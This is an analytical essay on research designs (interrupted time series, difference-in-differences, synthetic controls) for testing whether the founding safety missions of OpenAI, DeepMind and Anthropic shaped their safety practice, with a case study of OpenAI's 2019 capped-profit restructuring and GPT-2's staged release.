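# Changes over time within OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as evidence on whether a founding mission affects safety practice

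## The question, the three firms and the dates of change

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are three leading developers of artificial intelligence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) states that the wish to reduce large-scale risks from AI, such as accidents and deliberate misuse, was an important motive in founding all three. Since then OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, DeepMind has become part of Google, and Anthropic has grown from a small research company into a publicly traded one. It is an open question whether the original purpose has affected how carefully these firms build and release their systems, and their histories are one possible source of evidence.

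Comparing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with developers that never declared such a mission cannot isolate the mission's effect, because other differences between the firms arrived together with it. If Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly than a rival does, the mission could be the reason, but so could its different founders, investors or customers, or the fact that its researchers chose to work there.

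Comparing one firm with its own past removes part of the difficulty. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, most of the staff moved into it and the research programme carried on (OpenAI, 2019). If OpenAI's conduct had changed sharply the next month, the founders' temperament and who had joined in 2015 could not have explained the change, since those were the same before and after. Comparisons over time have different complications, above all new technology and new competitors.

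### Four terms

A firm's *founding mission* is the purpose it declared when it was set up. For these three firms, that purpose was to build AI that is safe or that benefits humanity. A firm's *safety practice* is what outsiders can observe it doing about risk: testing systems before release, delaying releases, publishing safety research, staffing safety teams and keeping its commitments. Mission statements do not count as safety practice, even when they emphasize safety.

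The *mission effect* is the difference between a firm's safety practice and what that practice would have been without the mission. It does not include all of a firm's safety work, because a firm with no mission would still do some. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and more useful products as business incentives for such work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from the three firms for January 2022 to July 2024, 31 concerned better ways of using human feedback. A mission may have led to some of those papers, but a purely commercial developer would also have had good reason to write many of them.

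A *governance change* is a change in a firm's legal form, ownership or control that alters how strongly the mission binds it. The definition focuses on binding because no firm can undo having declared its founding purpose, and all three still profess some version of theirs. Who can enforce the purpose and the consequences of ignoring it can change over time. Within-firm evidence therefore bears most directly on the legal tie, and less directly on the convictions of the people inside, which may survive a governance change.

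Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis because they thought it unclear how such values would shape research priorities, and because they expected that firms might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rose. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, instead put OpenAI's history at the centre of their argument. They argue that the nonprofit mission helped OpenAI recruit leading researchers, that commercial goals then pushed the mission aside, and that most of the people who had defended it quit or lost their positions. They conclude that OpenAI's public-spirited and for-profit goals are apparently incompatible. Much of that sequence is documented, but it does not show what OpenAI would have done if it had remained a nonprofit while its technology became just as valuable. Isolating the mission's effect requires that comparison.

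### The legal forms

A nonprofit has a stated purpose and no shareholders. It may earn a surplus, but must spend it on that purpose rather than pay it out to owners. OpenAI chose this form "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", according to its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015).

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI used a structure it called a "capped-profit company". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

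A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with no limit on what shareholders can earn. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Delaware, where the company is incorporated, requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. The weak point is enforcement, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the PBC form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public.

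Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design as outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that, as a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

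### The founding purposes

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its goal was to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and that it would be free of any need to make money. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

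OpenAI has changed how it words its mission. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the founding announcement on the day it appeared, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reprinted, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that by the filing for 2024 only a single sentence remained, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. OpenAI's leaders mean that sentence when they say that the mission is unchanged. These changes show that a firm's current website is a poor guide to what the firm originally promised, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI ran fewer safety tests.

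DeepMind is a difficult case because its early public statements did not mention safety. In October 2014, some nine months after the sale to Google, its website summed up the mission in two words, "Solve Intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive, gave a longer version in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), where he said the aim from the start had been to answer the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The claim that concern about risk helped to motivate the founding rests on journalists' accounts, which Delaney and colleagues cite. Google DeepMind now describes its staff as working to build AI "safely and responsibly". Safety language therefore entered DeepMind's description of itself over roughly the same years that it disappeared from OpenAI's tax filings. The mission statements are weak evidence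 that Google's ownership made DeepMind more safety-minded, though it may have done so.

Anthropic stated its purpose in its first public announcement, which described it as "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of building more capable and reliable systems and deploying them "in a way that benefits people". Its legal purpose, set out in its certificate of incorporation, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic used those words when it introduced the Trust and again in its prospectus of October 2026, so its wording, unlike OpenAI's, has stayed the same through years of growth.

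### The dates

Of the changes that followed the three foundings, only OpenAI's altered the basic legal form of the firm.

| Firm | Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Founding as a nonprofit | Starting point |
| OpenAI | March 2019 | Creation of a capped-profit company under the nonprofit | Legal form and ownership; the nonprofit kept control |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Conversion of the capped-profit company into a PBC | Legal form and ownership; the nonprofit kept control |
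| DeepMind | 2010 | Founding as a private company in London | Starting point |
| DeepMind | January 2014 | Sale to Google | Ownership |
| DeepMind | April 2023 | Merger with Google Brain, another AI group inside Google | Scale and internal organisation; same owner |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Founding as a PBC | Starting point |
| Anthropic | 2023 | Long-Term Benefit Trust takes its present form | Control; same legal form |
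| Anthropic | 2021 to 2026 | Growth in staff, funding and sales | Scale only |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange | Ownership, control and scale; same legal form |

(DeepMind's 2014 website gave the founding year as 2011. Hassabis and the company's later pages all give 2010.)

Both of OpenAI's changes loosened the limits on investors' profits. At first nobody could profit from the organisation as an owner, then investors could profit up to a cap, and since October 2025 they have held ordinary stock with no cap. Control has changed much less, at least on paper. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company when the conversion closed and appoints all of its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the chair of the board, Taylor (2025), presented the conversion as leaving the mission unchanged. OpenAI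 is therefore the best place to look for an abrupt change in safety practice when financial limits loosened. Between the two changes, the capped-profit company kept the same legal form while growing from around 100 employees in March 2019 to about 770 (Feldman and colleagues' figure) by November 2023. If its conduct shifted during those years, the 2025 conversion cannot have been the cause, unless people were already acting in expectation of it.

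Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and there is very little public record of DeepMind's safety practice before then to compare with what came after. The news report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the price at between $400 million and $500 million and described a start-up with a single-page website.

The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain poses a different problem, because it is doubtful whether the merged unit counts as the same firm as the old DeepMind. In a note published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis told staff that the two groups would become "a single, focused unit" and would need to work faster. Google Brain had started in 2011 to find out how modern AI could transform Google's products, so the merged unit brought together people hired for different purposes. Delaney and colleagues counted papers from DeepMind but not Google Brain up to April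 2023, and from the whole merged unit afterwards. A rise in safety papers on such a count could be due solely to the increase in staff.

Of the three firms, Anthropic comes closest to having grown without changing its legal form, as it was a PBC throughout. It raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021 and had about 40 people at the time of its second, as it reported then. Its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than 600 times the first round and the largest such sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If its safety practice weakened during this growth, a change of legal form cannot explain it, and commercial pressure becomes a much more likely explanation.

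"Constant" needs qualifying, because control of Anthropic did change. The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, which appeared to bind the company more tightly to its mission as the commercial stakes rose. Then, with the listing, a company that the co-founders own received a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. That protects the founders from outside investors who might want to cut safety spending, but it also means that, outside the Trust's seats, the mission depends heavily on what the seven co-founders want.

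## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot identify

Comparing OpenAI's safety practice in 2018 and 2026 cannot reveal any constant effect of its founding mission, because that effect would be present in both years. There is no earlier period to compare against, since OpenAI did not exist before it had a mission. A comparison over time can therefore detect only changes in how strongly the mission binds the firm.

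*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) uses phenylketonuria to show why some causes are harder to study than others. This inherited disorder causes intellectual disability unless the child starts a special diet in the first weeks of life. The genetic defect is a cause of the disability, but researchers cannot give it to some infants and not others. They can vary the diet, which makes its effects much easier to establish. A founding mission is like the defect, because nobody can rerun OpenAI's founding in 2015 without it, while a governance change is more like the diet.

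Even the diet's effect is hard to measure by comparing the same infants before and after they start it. Infants who start at three months are also older afterwards, and the first three months without it may have done permanent damage. A firm that loosens its mission after several years likewise keeps some of what those years produced, such as the researchers it attracted and the routines they set up.

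If a firm loosens the legal tie to its mission and its testing stays the same, a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the mission never affected testing or affected it all along through people and habits that the new legal form left alone. If testing falls and other explanations can be ruled out, the fall would suggest that the old tie had kept testing at a higher level. The size of the fall could still understate the mission's whole effect, because it would leave out whatever the mission continued to contribute in other ways.

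### Measuring a change against the firm's own trend

The crudest comparison uses one measurement before the change and one after it. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 guide to research on teaching, introduce this design as a "bad example" because anything else that happened between the two measurements could explain the difference. A series of measurements is much better. They sketch several series with the same jump at the moment of the change. In some, the measurements are otherwise steady, so the jump stands out. In others, similar jumps occur when no change was made, so inferring an effect would be unjustified.

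The usual way to get an estimate from such a series is the interrupted time series model:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Here Y(t) is the measure of safety practice at time t, for example the number of days a firm tests its models before release, and T is the date of the governance change. D(t) is a switch that equals 0 before T and 1 after it. The four coefficients have these meanings:

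- b0 is the level of the measure at the start of the record.
- b1 is the trend before the change, meaning how much the measure was already rising or falling each month.
- b2 is the sudden jump at the change.
- b3 is the difference between the new monthly trend and the old one.

The error term covers the remaining month-to-month variation. *Evaluation of a quality improvement intervention for obstetric and neonatal care*, a study of public health facilities in India, fitted an equation of this form to the monthly share of women who received particular services.

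The old trend line, b0 + b1·t, extended past T, is the estimate of the counterfactual, or what the firm would have done without the change. The estimated effect at any later date is the gap between the record and that line, which is b2 + b3·(t − T). If testing time immediately fell 20 days below the old trend and then fell one further day below it each month, the estimated effect after a year would be a fall of 32 days.

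In this model, b0 includes the founding mission's constant effect, along with the effects of the founders' temperament and every other fixed feature of the firm. If the mission also made testing increase steadily, b1 includes part of its effect too. More data would make the estimates of b0 and b1 more precise but would not separate the mission's share of either.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the design for changes that happen at a clearly defined time. They also call it essential to state beforehand what form the effect should take (a jump, a new trend, or both) and after what delay, a step researchers often skip. Campbell and Stanley also require this. Someone who first finds the steepest fall in a record and then looks for an event just before it will nearly always find one.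 This is a particular risk with AI companies, because their governance changes have several plausible dates, from the first press report to the final signature.

The method works poorly for slow changes. Campbell (1969) warns in *Reforms as Experiments* that nobody can distinguish a gradual reform from all the other influences continually at work. The small number of model releases is also a problem. If a firm released six major models before a change and four after it, an analyst would have to estimate four coefficients from only ten observations of testing time.

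### Adding a comparison firm

A comparison firm can account, at least in part, for something new that happened to the whole industry after T, which an extended trend line cannot. *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor* (Ashenfelter, 2014) recounts the practical origin of this idea. In 1972 the department hired Ashenfelter to direct an office that would find out, among other things, whether a federal job-training programme raised its participants' incomes. Participants earned less than other workers both before and after the training, so comparing the two groups directly was not credible. The office instead measured the change in participants' earnings and subtracted the change in other workers' earnings over the same period.

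This is difference-in-differences. For a firm's testing time, the formula is:

estimated effect = (changed firm after − changed firm before) − (comparison firm after − comparison firm before)

Comparing each firm before and after a change removes the effect of anything about the firm that stays constant. Subtracting the comparison firm's change over the same period also removes the effect of trends common to both firms.

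The formula gives the right answer only if, without the governance change, the changed firm's practice would have moved by the same amount as the comparison firm's. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and it does not require the two firms to start at the same level. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe what the changed firm would have done without the change, but it is more believable if the two firms moved together for a long time beforehand. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) lists possible violations of parallel trends as one of the three main concerns of recent work on the method.

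An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on such assumptions. Suppose a firm changes its legal form and its testing before release falls from 120 days to 60, while testing at a comparison firm falls from 100 days to 70. Testing fell by 60 days at the first firm and by 30 at the comparison firm, so the estimated effect of the change in legal form is −60 − (−30) = −30 days.

Now suppose that the comparison firm lost 10 of its 30 days because it did not want to release its models later than the changed firm. Without the governance change, it would have lost only 20 days. The effect is then −60 − (−20) = −40 days, and the original estimate was too small in magnitude.

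Suppose instead that the comparison firm did not react, but the changed firm had already cut its testing from 140 days to 120 because it expected the new legal form. If the comparison firm's testing stayed at 100 days during that earlier period, the changed firm's decline should be measured from 140 days. Its testing fell by 80 days in all, so the effect is −80 − (−30) = −50 days.

The firm may instead have made the early cut from 140 to 120 days because it was already shortening its tests for reasons of its own, and it might have cut another 20 days whatever its legal form. With that cut and the 30 days that both firms lost, its testing would have fallen to 70 days without the governance change, so the effect of the change would be only −10 days. The estimated effect is therefore −50 or −10 days depending on why the firm made the early cut, which cannot be determined from the testing figures.

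The estimated effect also depends on whether we assume industry conditions cut testing by the same number of days or the same percentage at both firms. The comparison firm lost 30 days, which was 30% of its testing time. If industry conditions alone would also have cut the changed firm's testing by 30%, it would have gone from 120 days to 84, and the estimated effect would be −24 days.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes how to build a comparison when no single unaffected unit is similar enough. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unaffected units, with weights chosen to make it resemble the affected unit before the change. The paper's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. Even before 1990, a simple average of other industrial countries did not track West Germany's income, but a weighted average of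 Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) tracked it closely for the three decades before reunification.

That study had 16 countries to choose from, but a study of one of the three AI firms has only the other two, and both have had governance changes of their own. Abadie advises leaving out comparison units that went through a similar change, which could leave no firms to average. If the record is short, a mixture of firms may also match the affected firm by luck and then diverge from it for reasons unrelated to the change being studied.

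### How the comparison can go wrong

Methodologists have listed many threats to before-and-after comparisons, but Shadish and colleagues say that no list is complete and that inside knowledge of the setting is a better guide. At AI companies, current and former employees hold much of that knowledge, and they may have a stake in the answer. Campbell adds that a rival explanation weakens a finding only if it is plausible. For these firms, seven rival explanations are plausible.

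#### The firm chose the change

Firms choose when to change their legal form, and their reasons may also affect safety practice. Campbell calls such a change a "cosymptom" of the condition that led to it. A firm that needs a lot of money to keep up with its rivals may change its legal form to attract investors and also shorten its safety tests to release sooner. Competition would have caused both changes, so they would occur together even if the legal change had no effect on testing.

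Campbell's best-known example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, which followed a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But governments tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the following year is likely to be better anyway. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, chiefly because deaths in Connecticut kept falling faster than in four comparable states over the following years. Similarly, if a firm reforms its governance straight after a safety scandal and its safety record then improves, the record might have improved anyway.

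Ashenfelter found a similar pattern among the trainees. Their earnings had dropped sharply just before they joined the programme, so difference-in-differences gave quite different results depending on which months counted as "before". If workers join at a low point, some of their later recovery would have happened without any training. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* uses a large social experiment to find out what people who had chosen to enter a training programme would have earned without it, and reports that both before-and-after and difference-in-differences estimates failed in that setting. Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment solved the problem in a transparent and credible way, but no one is going to randomly assign legal forms to AI companies.

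#### Anticipation

People who expect a governance change may act on it early. Managers might start preparing for outside investors while lawyers are still negotiating, or a safety team might stop hiring because it expects a smaller budget. The "before" period then contains part of the effect, as with the invented firm, which had already cut its testing to 120 days when the change took place.

Abadie's remedy is to backdate the change to a time before anyone could have reacted to it. With synthetic controls, going back too far does not by itself distort the results, because the method estimates a separate effect for each period, and the earliest periods will show little or no effect. It is more likely to distort an interrupted time series model, which assumes a jump at one particular date. With either method, backdating shortens the record before the change and lengthens the period in which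 something else could have happened.

#### Shared events

Campbell and Stanley describe a 1940 classroom study in which a researcher measured how students' attitudes changed after they read Nazi propaganda. France fell during the study, and that news was more likely than the reading to have changed the students' attitudes.

Laws, rival products and technical advances can do the same to a study of AI firms, and the risk grows with the time between measurements. A comparison firm helps only if the event affects both firms about equally. A competitor's new chatbot, for example, may seriously threaten a firm that depends on subscriptions but barely affect one whose parent company earns its money from advertising. Subtracting one firm's reaction from the other's would then leave part of the event's effect in the estimate.

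#### Staff turnover

Teams carry out pre-release tests, and their members may change. When a measure reflects a group's joint output, Campbell and Stanley advise recording who left and who replaced them, so that a coincidental change of personnel is not mistaken for an effect.

If the head of a safety team at a mission-driven firm leaves for family reasons in the month of a conversion, the departure is a confounder. But if that person leaves because of the conversion, the departure is part of the conversion's effect on safety practice, and an analyst who adjusts for it will remove some of that effect. The two cases look identical in a staff list, so telling them apart takes evidence about why people left, and departing employees do not always give their reasons in public.

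#### Changed measurement

When Orlando Wilson took over and reorganised the Chicago police, recorded thefts of less than $50 rose sharply. Wilson had predicted the rise because his reform included recording complaints that officers had previously left unrecorded. Recorded murders, which are harder to omit, barely changed.

A change of governance can alter a company's records in the same way. New management may publish longer safety reports, count automated checks as testing, or stop reporting something the company used to report. Campbell advises keeping an imperfect measure going rather than switching to a better one at the time of the reform, and using several measures with different weaknesses. Outsiders cannot make an AI firm keep its old measures, but they can use several measures themselves and give more weight to facts that are hard to redefine, such as the date a model became available.

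#### Several changes at once

The interrupted time series model has only one indicator, D(t), so b2 and b3 include the effects of everything that begins at T. A conversion may bring a new legal form, new shareholders, new directors and a large amount of money in the same week. The model can estimate the combined effect of these changes, but not the effect of the legal form alone. Separating their effects requires an episode in which only one of these changes occurred.

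The effect of a change is also harder to interpret when the same firm has changed before. Campbell and Stanley note that the effects of an earlier treatment usually cannot be erased. Six years as a capped-profit company had already shaped OpenAI before its 2025 conversion, so the conversion may have had a different effect than a direct move from nonprofit to PBC would have had.

The opposite danger is that nothing of substance changed. Ashenfelter insists that researchers first show that a treatment exists. A minimum-wage law, for example, can leave actual wages where they were. Similarly, a company can adopt a new charter while the same people keep making the same decisions for the same reasons. If its testing then stays the same, that is not evidence about what a real loosening of the mission would do.

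#### Interference

Difference-in-differences assumes that a change at one firm does not affect the comparison firm. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so one firm's change can easily alter how another behaves. If the rival responds by testing less too, the estimate will be too small, as in the invented example. If the rival responds by testing more to win over cautious customers, the estimate will be too large.

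In Abadie's German example, reunification may have drawn West German demand and investment away from Austria and Switzerland and towards the East. If so, it hurt the comparison countries too, and the study understated the cost to West Germany. Researchers can guard against this by dropping any unit that might have reacted, but the firms that resemble each other most, and therefore make the best comparisons, are also the most likely to react to each other.

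### Why three firms are too few for a significance test

Suppose that a study overcame all these problems and found a large effect. One would still want to know how often a difference of that size turns up by chance. For synthetic controls, the usual answer comes from reassigning the change. The analyst pretends that each comparison firm in turn was the one that changed, and repeats the whole calculation. For every firm j this gives a ratio r(j): how badly the synthetic control predicts the firm's record after the date of the change, divided by how badly it did so before. A large ratio means that the firm departed from its expected path. The p-value is:

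p = (number of firms with r(j) at least as large as the changed firm's) ÷ (total number of firms)

The changed firm always counts towards the numerator, since its ratio is at least as large as itself. With only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/3. Even if one firm abandoned safety testing and the other two carried on as before, the result would be p = 0.33, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Longer records and better measures would not lower this minimum; only adding firms would, and reaching 0.05 would take at least 20. There are not 20 developers similar enough to these three to make the test meaningful.

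Some of the reassignments would also have no clear meaning. Abadie raises this problem about German reunification, asking which country France would have reunified with. Assuming that Anthropic converted to a PBC in October 2025 has the same problem, since it had been one from the start.

Instead of reassigning the firm, an analyst can reassign the date and check whether the jump at T is larger than the jumps at other times. In Connecticut, the fall in deaths after the crackdown was the largest in the record, but only slightly larger than the falls in three other years. This test needs a long series, and its results need caution because neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so 40 monthly figures contain less information than 40 independent ones.

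### What the rival explanations predict

Because formal tests aren't feasible, the argument has to rest mainly on timing and on patterns across several episodes. Campbell and Stanley defend this kind of reasoning on grounds of parsimony, arguing that a single explanation for several separate changes is more credible than one that needs a different coincidence for each. They also hold that no single time series is conclusive and that a result should recur in different settings before anyone relies on it.

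Five explanations are worth testing this way. If the legal form matters, practice should change abruptly when the legal form changes, or somewhat earlier if people expected the change, and b2 in the model should be large. Commercial pressure builds more gradually, so its effect should appear mostly as a trend, with sharper changes when a rival releases something important.

If particular people matter most, safety practice should change when they leave, whatever the firm's legal form at the time. Such a change would still be compatible with the mission having an effect, because a mission may work mainly by attracting people who care about safety. In that case, the effect could survive a change of legal form but disappear after a few resignations.

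As models become more capable and more dangerous, even a firm with no founding mission has more reason to test them, so safety work should rise. This effect is the opposite of commercial pressure's, and it complicates every other comparison. For example, a firm that tested for 60 days in both 2022 and 2026 may have become much less careful relative to the risk.

Outside rules should change safety practice at all the firms they cover at about the same time, including developers that never declared a safety mission. This makes outside rules the easiest of the five to recognise, unless firms comply early or some were already doing what the rules require.

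The explanations can all be partly true, and in many episodes they predict the same thing. For example, a conversion during a sales boom, with resignations in the same month, fits the first three rows of the table below equally well. The informative episodes are those in which one factor changes while the others stay the same.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
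|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Breaks at the dates of legal changes, or shortly before them | No break at those dates; equally large changes while the legal form stays the same |
| People | Breaks when influential leaders or safety staff leave | Practice continues unchanged after they have gone |
| Commercial pressure | Less testing and faster releases as revenue grows and rivals advance | Practice holds steady or improves while sales and competition increase |
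| Capability | More safety work as models become more dangerous | Safety work stays flat or shrinks while the risk grows |
| Outside rules | Firms under the same rules move together, with or without a safety mission | One firm moves alone, or firms move with no new rule in sight |

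## OpenAI's move to a capped-profit company in 2019

OpenAI operated purely as a nonprofit for a little over three years. When it announced its founding in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its donors had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years.

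Safety was one of several lines of work at OpenAI even while it was a nonprofit. In April 2018, Jack Clark, who led its policy work, told Congress that much of its research aimed to extend what AI could do in particular areas (Clark, 2018). He said OpenAI had also released code and tools for other researchers, built a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2, worked on public policy, and studied how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable.

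OpenAI published its Charter in the same month, as The Next Web (2018) reported. The Charter's best-known promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and help it instead, has a loose trigger. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, and gave as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would estimate those odds or decide which rivals qualified. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps this promise only when a rival gets that close, so it is no help in measuring OpenAI's conduct in 2018 or 2019. (OpenAI's restated principles of April 2026 leave the promise out, according to index.vn.)

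The Charter is more useful as a record of OpenAI's early views on openness. Eleven months before it had any investors, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". A later fall in openness is therefore not, by itself, a departure from OpenAI's plans as a nonprofit.

### The terms of the new structure

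On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit became the general partner, which runs the business, and investors and employees became limited partners, who share in the profits.

Two sets of terms tied the partnership to the mission, and the first concerned control. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts. Investors and employees also signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money as a result.

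The second set of terms capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

Below the cap, an investor gains as much from an extra dollar of profit as in any other company. Feldman and colleagues quote a journalist's complaint that the cap was so high "that it might as well not exist". OpenAI expected that if it built AGI, it would generate orders of magnitude more than it would owe its investors and staff. It later explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Both views can be right, because the cap could restrain a company on the verge of AGI but did nothing to relieve the pressure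 to bring a product to market in 2020.

Board member Holden Karnofsky objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit, according to a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. He voted against the structure according to notes from the time, but abstained according to OpenAI's minutes.

### Rising costs and Microsoft's money

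OpenAI said it made the change because it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. The most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, it said, and it had decided to grow much faster than originally planned. It had spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total expenses, according to tax filings cited by AI Business (2019). It had also lost its main backer, Elon Musk, who left the board in February 2018 after giving $38 million by OpenAI's count, as Axios reported in *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*.

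Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than 120 times what OpenAI had spent on cloud computing in 2017. Chief executive Sam Altman said most of the money would go on computing power, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

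OpenAI therefore chose the new legal form in response to rising costs. Those costs gave it a reason to seek revenue whatever its legal form, so its becoming more commercial after 2019 is not in itself evidence that the new form was the cause. OpenAI's behaviour in 2018 is also a poor guide to what it would have done without the change. As a nonprofit, it could also have sold access to its models, or it might have failed to raise enough money to build GPT-3, leaving no release to compare.

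Fundraising was already causing conflict when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit. In 2017, executives discussed getting rival governments to fund OpenAI, partly by making it seem dangerous not to. Brockman has said he was not serious, but Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI dropped the idea only after several employees talked about quitting.

Microsoft's investment may also have weakened the Charter in a way not visible in the March terms. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, headed by the promise to assist a rival. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman agreed, but in June Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei had a colleague confirm it. Altman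 says he doesn't remember this exchange.

In March OpenAI had specifically said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. A veto over mergers could have blocked such a merger, though it would not have stopped OpenAI from shelving its own project or lending researchers to a rival. If the account is accurate, the Microsoft deal weakened an important part of the legal tie four months after the date a before-and-after comparison would normally use.

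### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published 25 days before it announced the new structure, OpenAI said it would withhold the full version of GPT-2. This is its best-documented safety decision from the period. GPT-2 was a language model, a system trained to predict the next word in a text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It cited the Charter's sentence about publishing less and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

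The table gives the size of each model in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Date | Event | Parameters | Who could get the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Small GPT-2 | 124 million | Anyone |
| March 2019 | Capped-profit company announced | | |
| May 2019 | Medium GPT-2 | 355 million | Anyone |
| August 2019 | Large GPT-2 | 774 million | Anyone |
| November 2019 | Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Anyone |
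| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Nobody outside; approved users could send it text |

OpenAI first presented the releases as a series in May 2019, when it introduced the term "staged release". MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's original stance. OpenAI thus decided to withhold the full model before it adopted the capped-profit structure, and planned the release in steps afterwards.

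Between the stages of GPT-2's release, outside researchers studied its risks. Cornell researchers found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

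OpenAI finished its cautious release of GPT-2 eight months after becoming a capped-profit company. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not immediately become less cautious, but GPT-2 was an easy test because OpenAI was not selling the model and had little to lose by waiting.

OpenAI may have held the model back in February for a less flattering reason, which was to protect something it hoped to sell. Lawyers were presumably already drafting the new structure by then. The November release counts against this explanation, because OpenAI gave away the full model, including its weights (the learned parameters), after it had taken on investors.

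Comparing OpenAI with other developers does not help much either. OpenAI noted in August 2019 that the software company Hugging Face and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. Because they followed OpenAI's example, the comparison suffers from interference, and their caution cannot show what OpenAI would have done without its mission.

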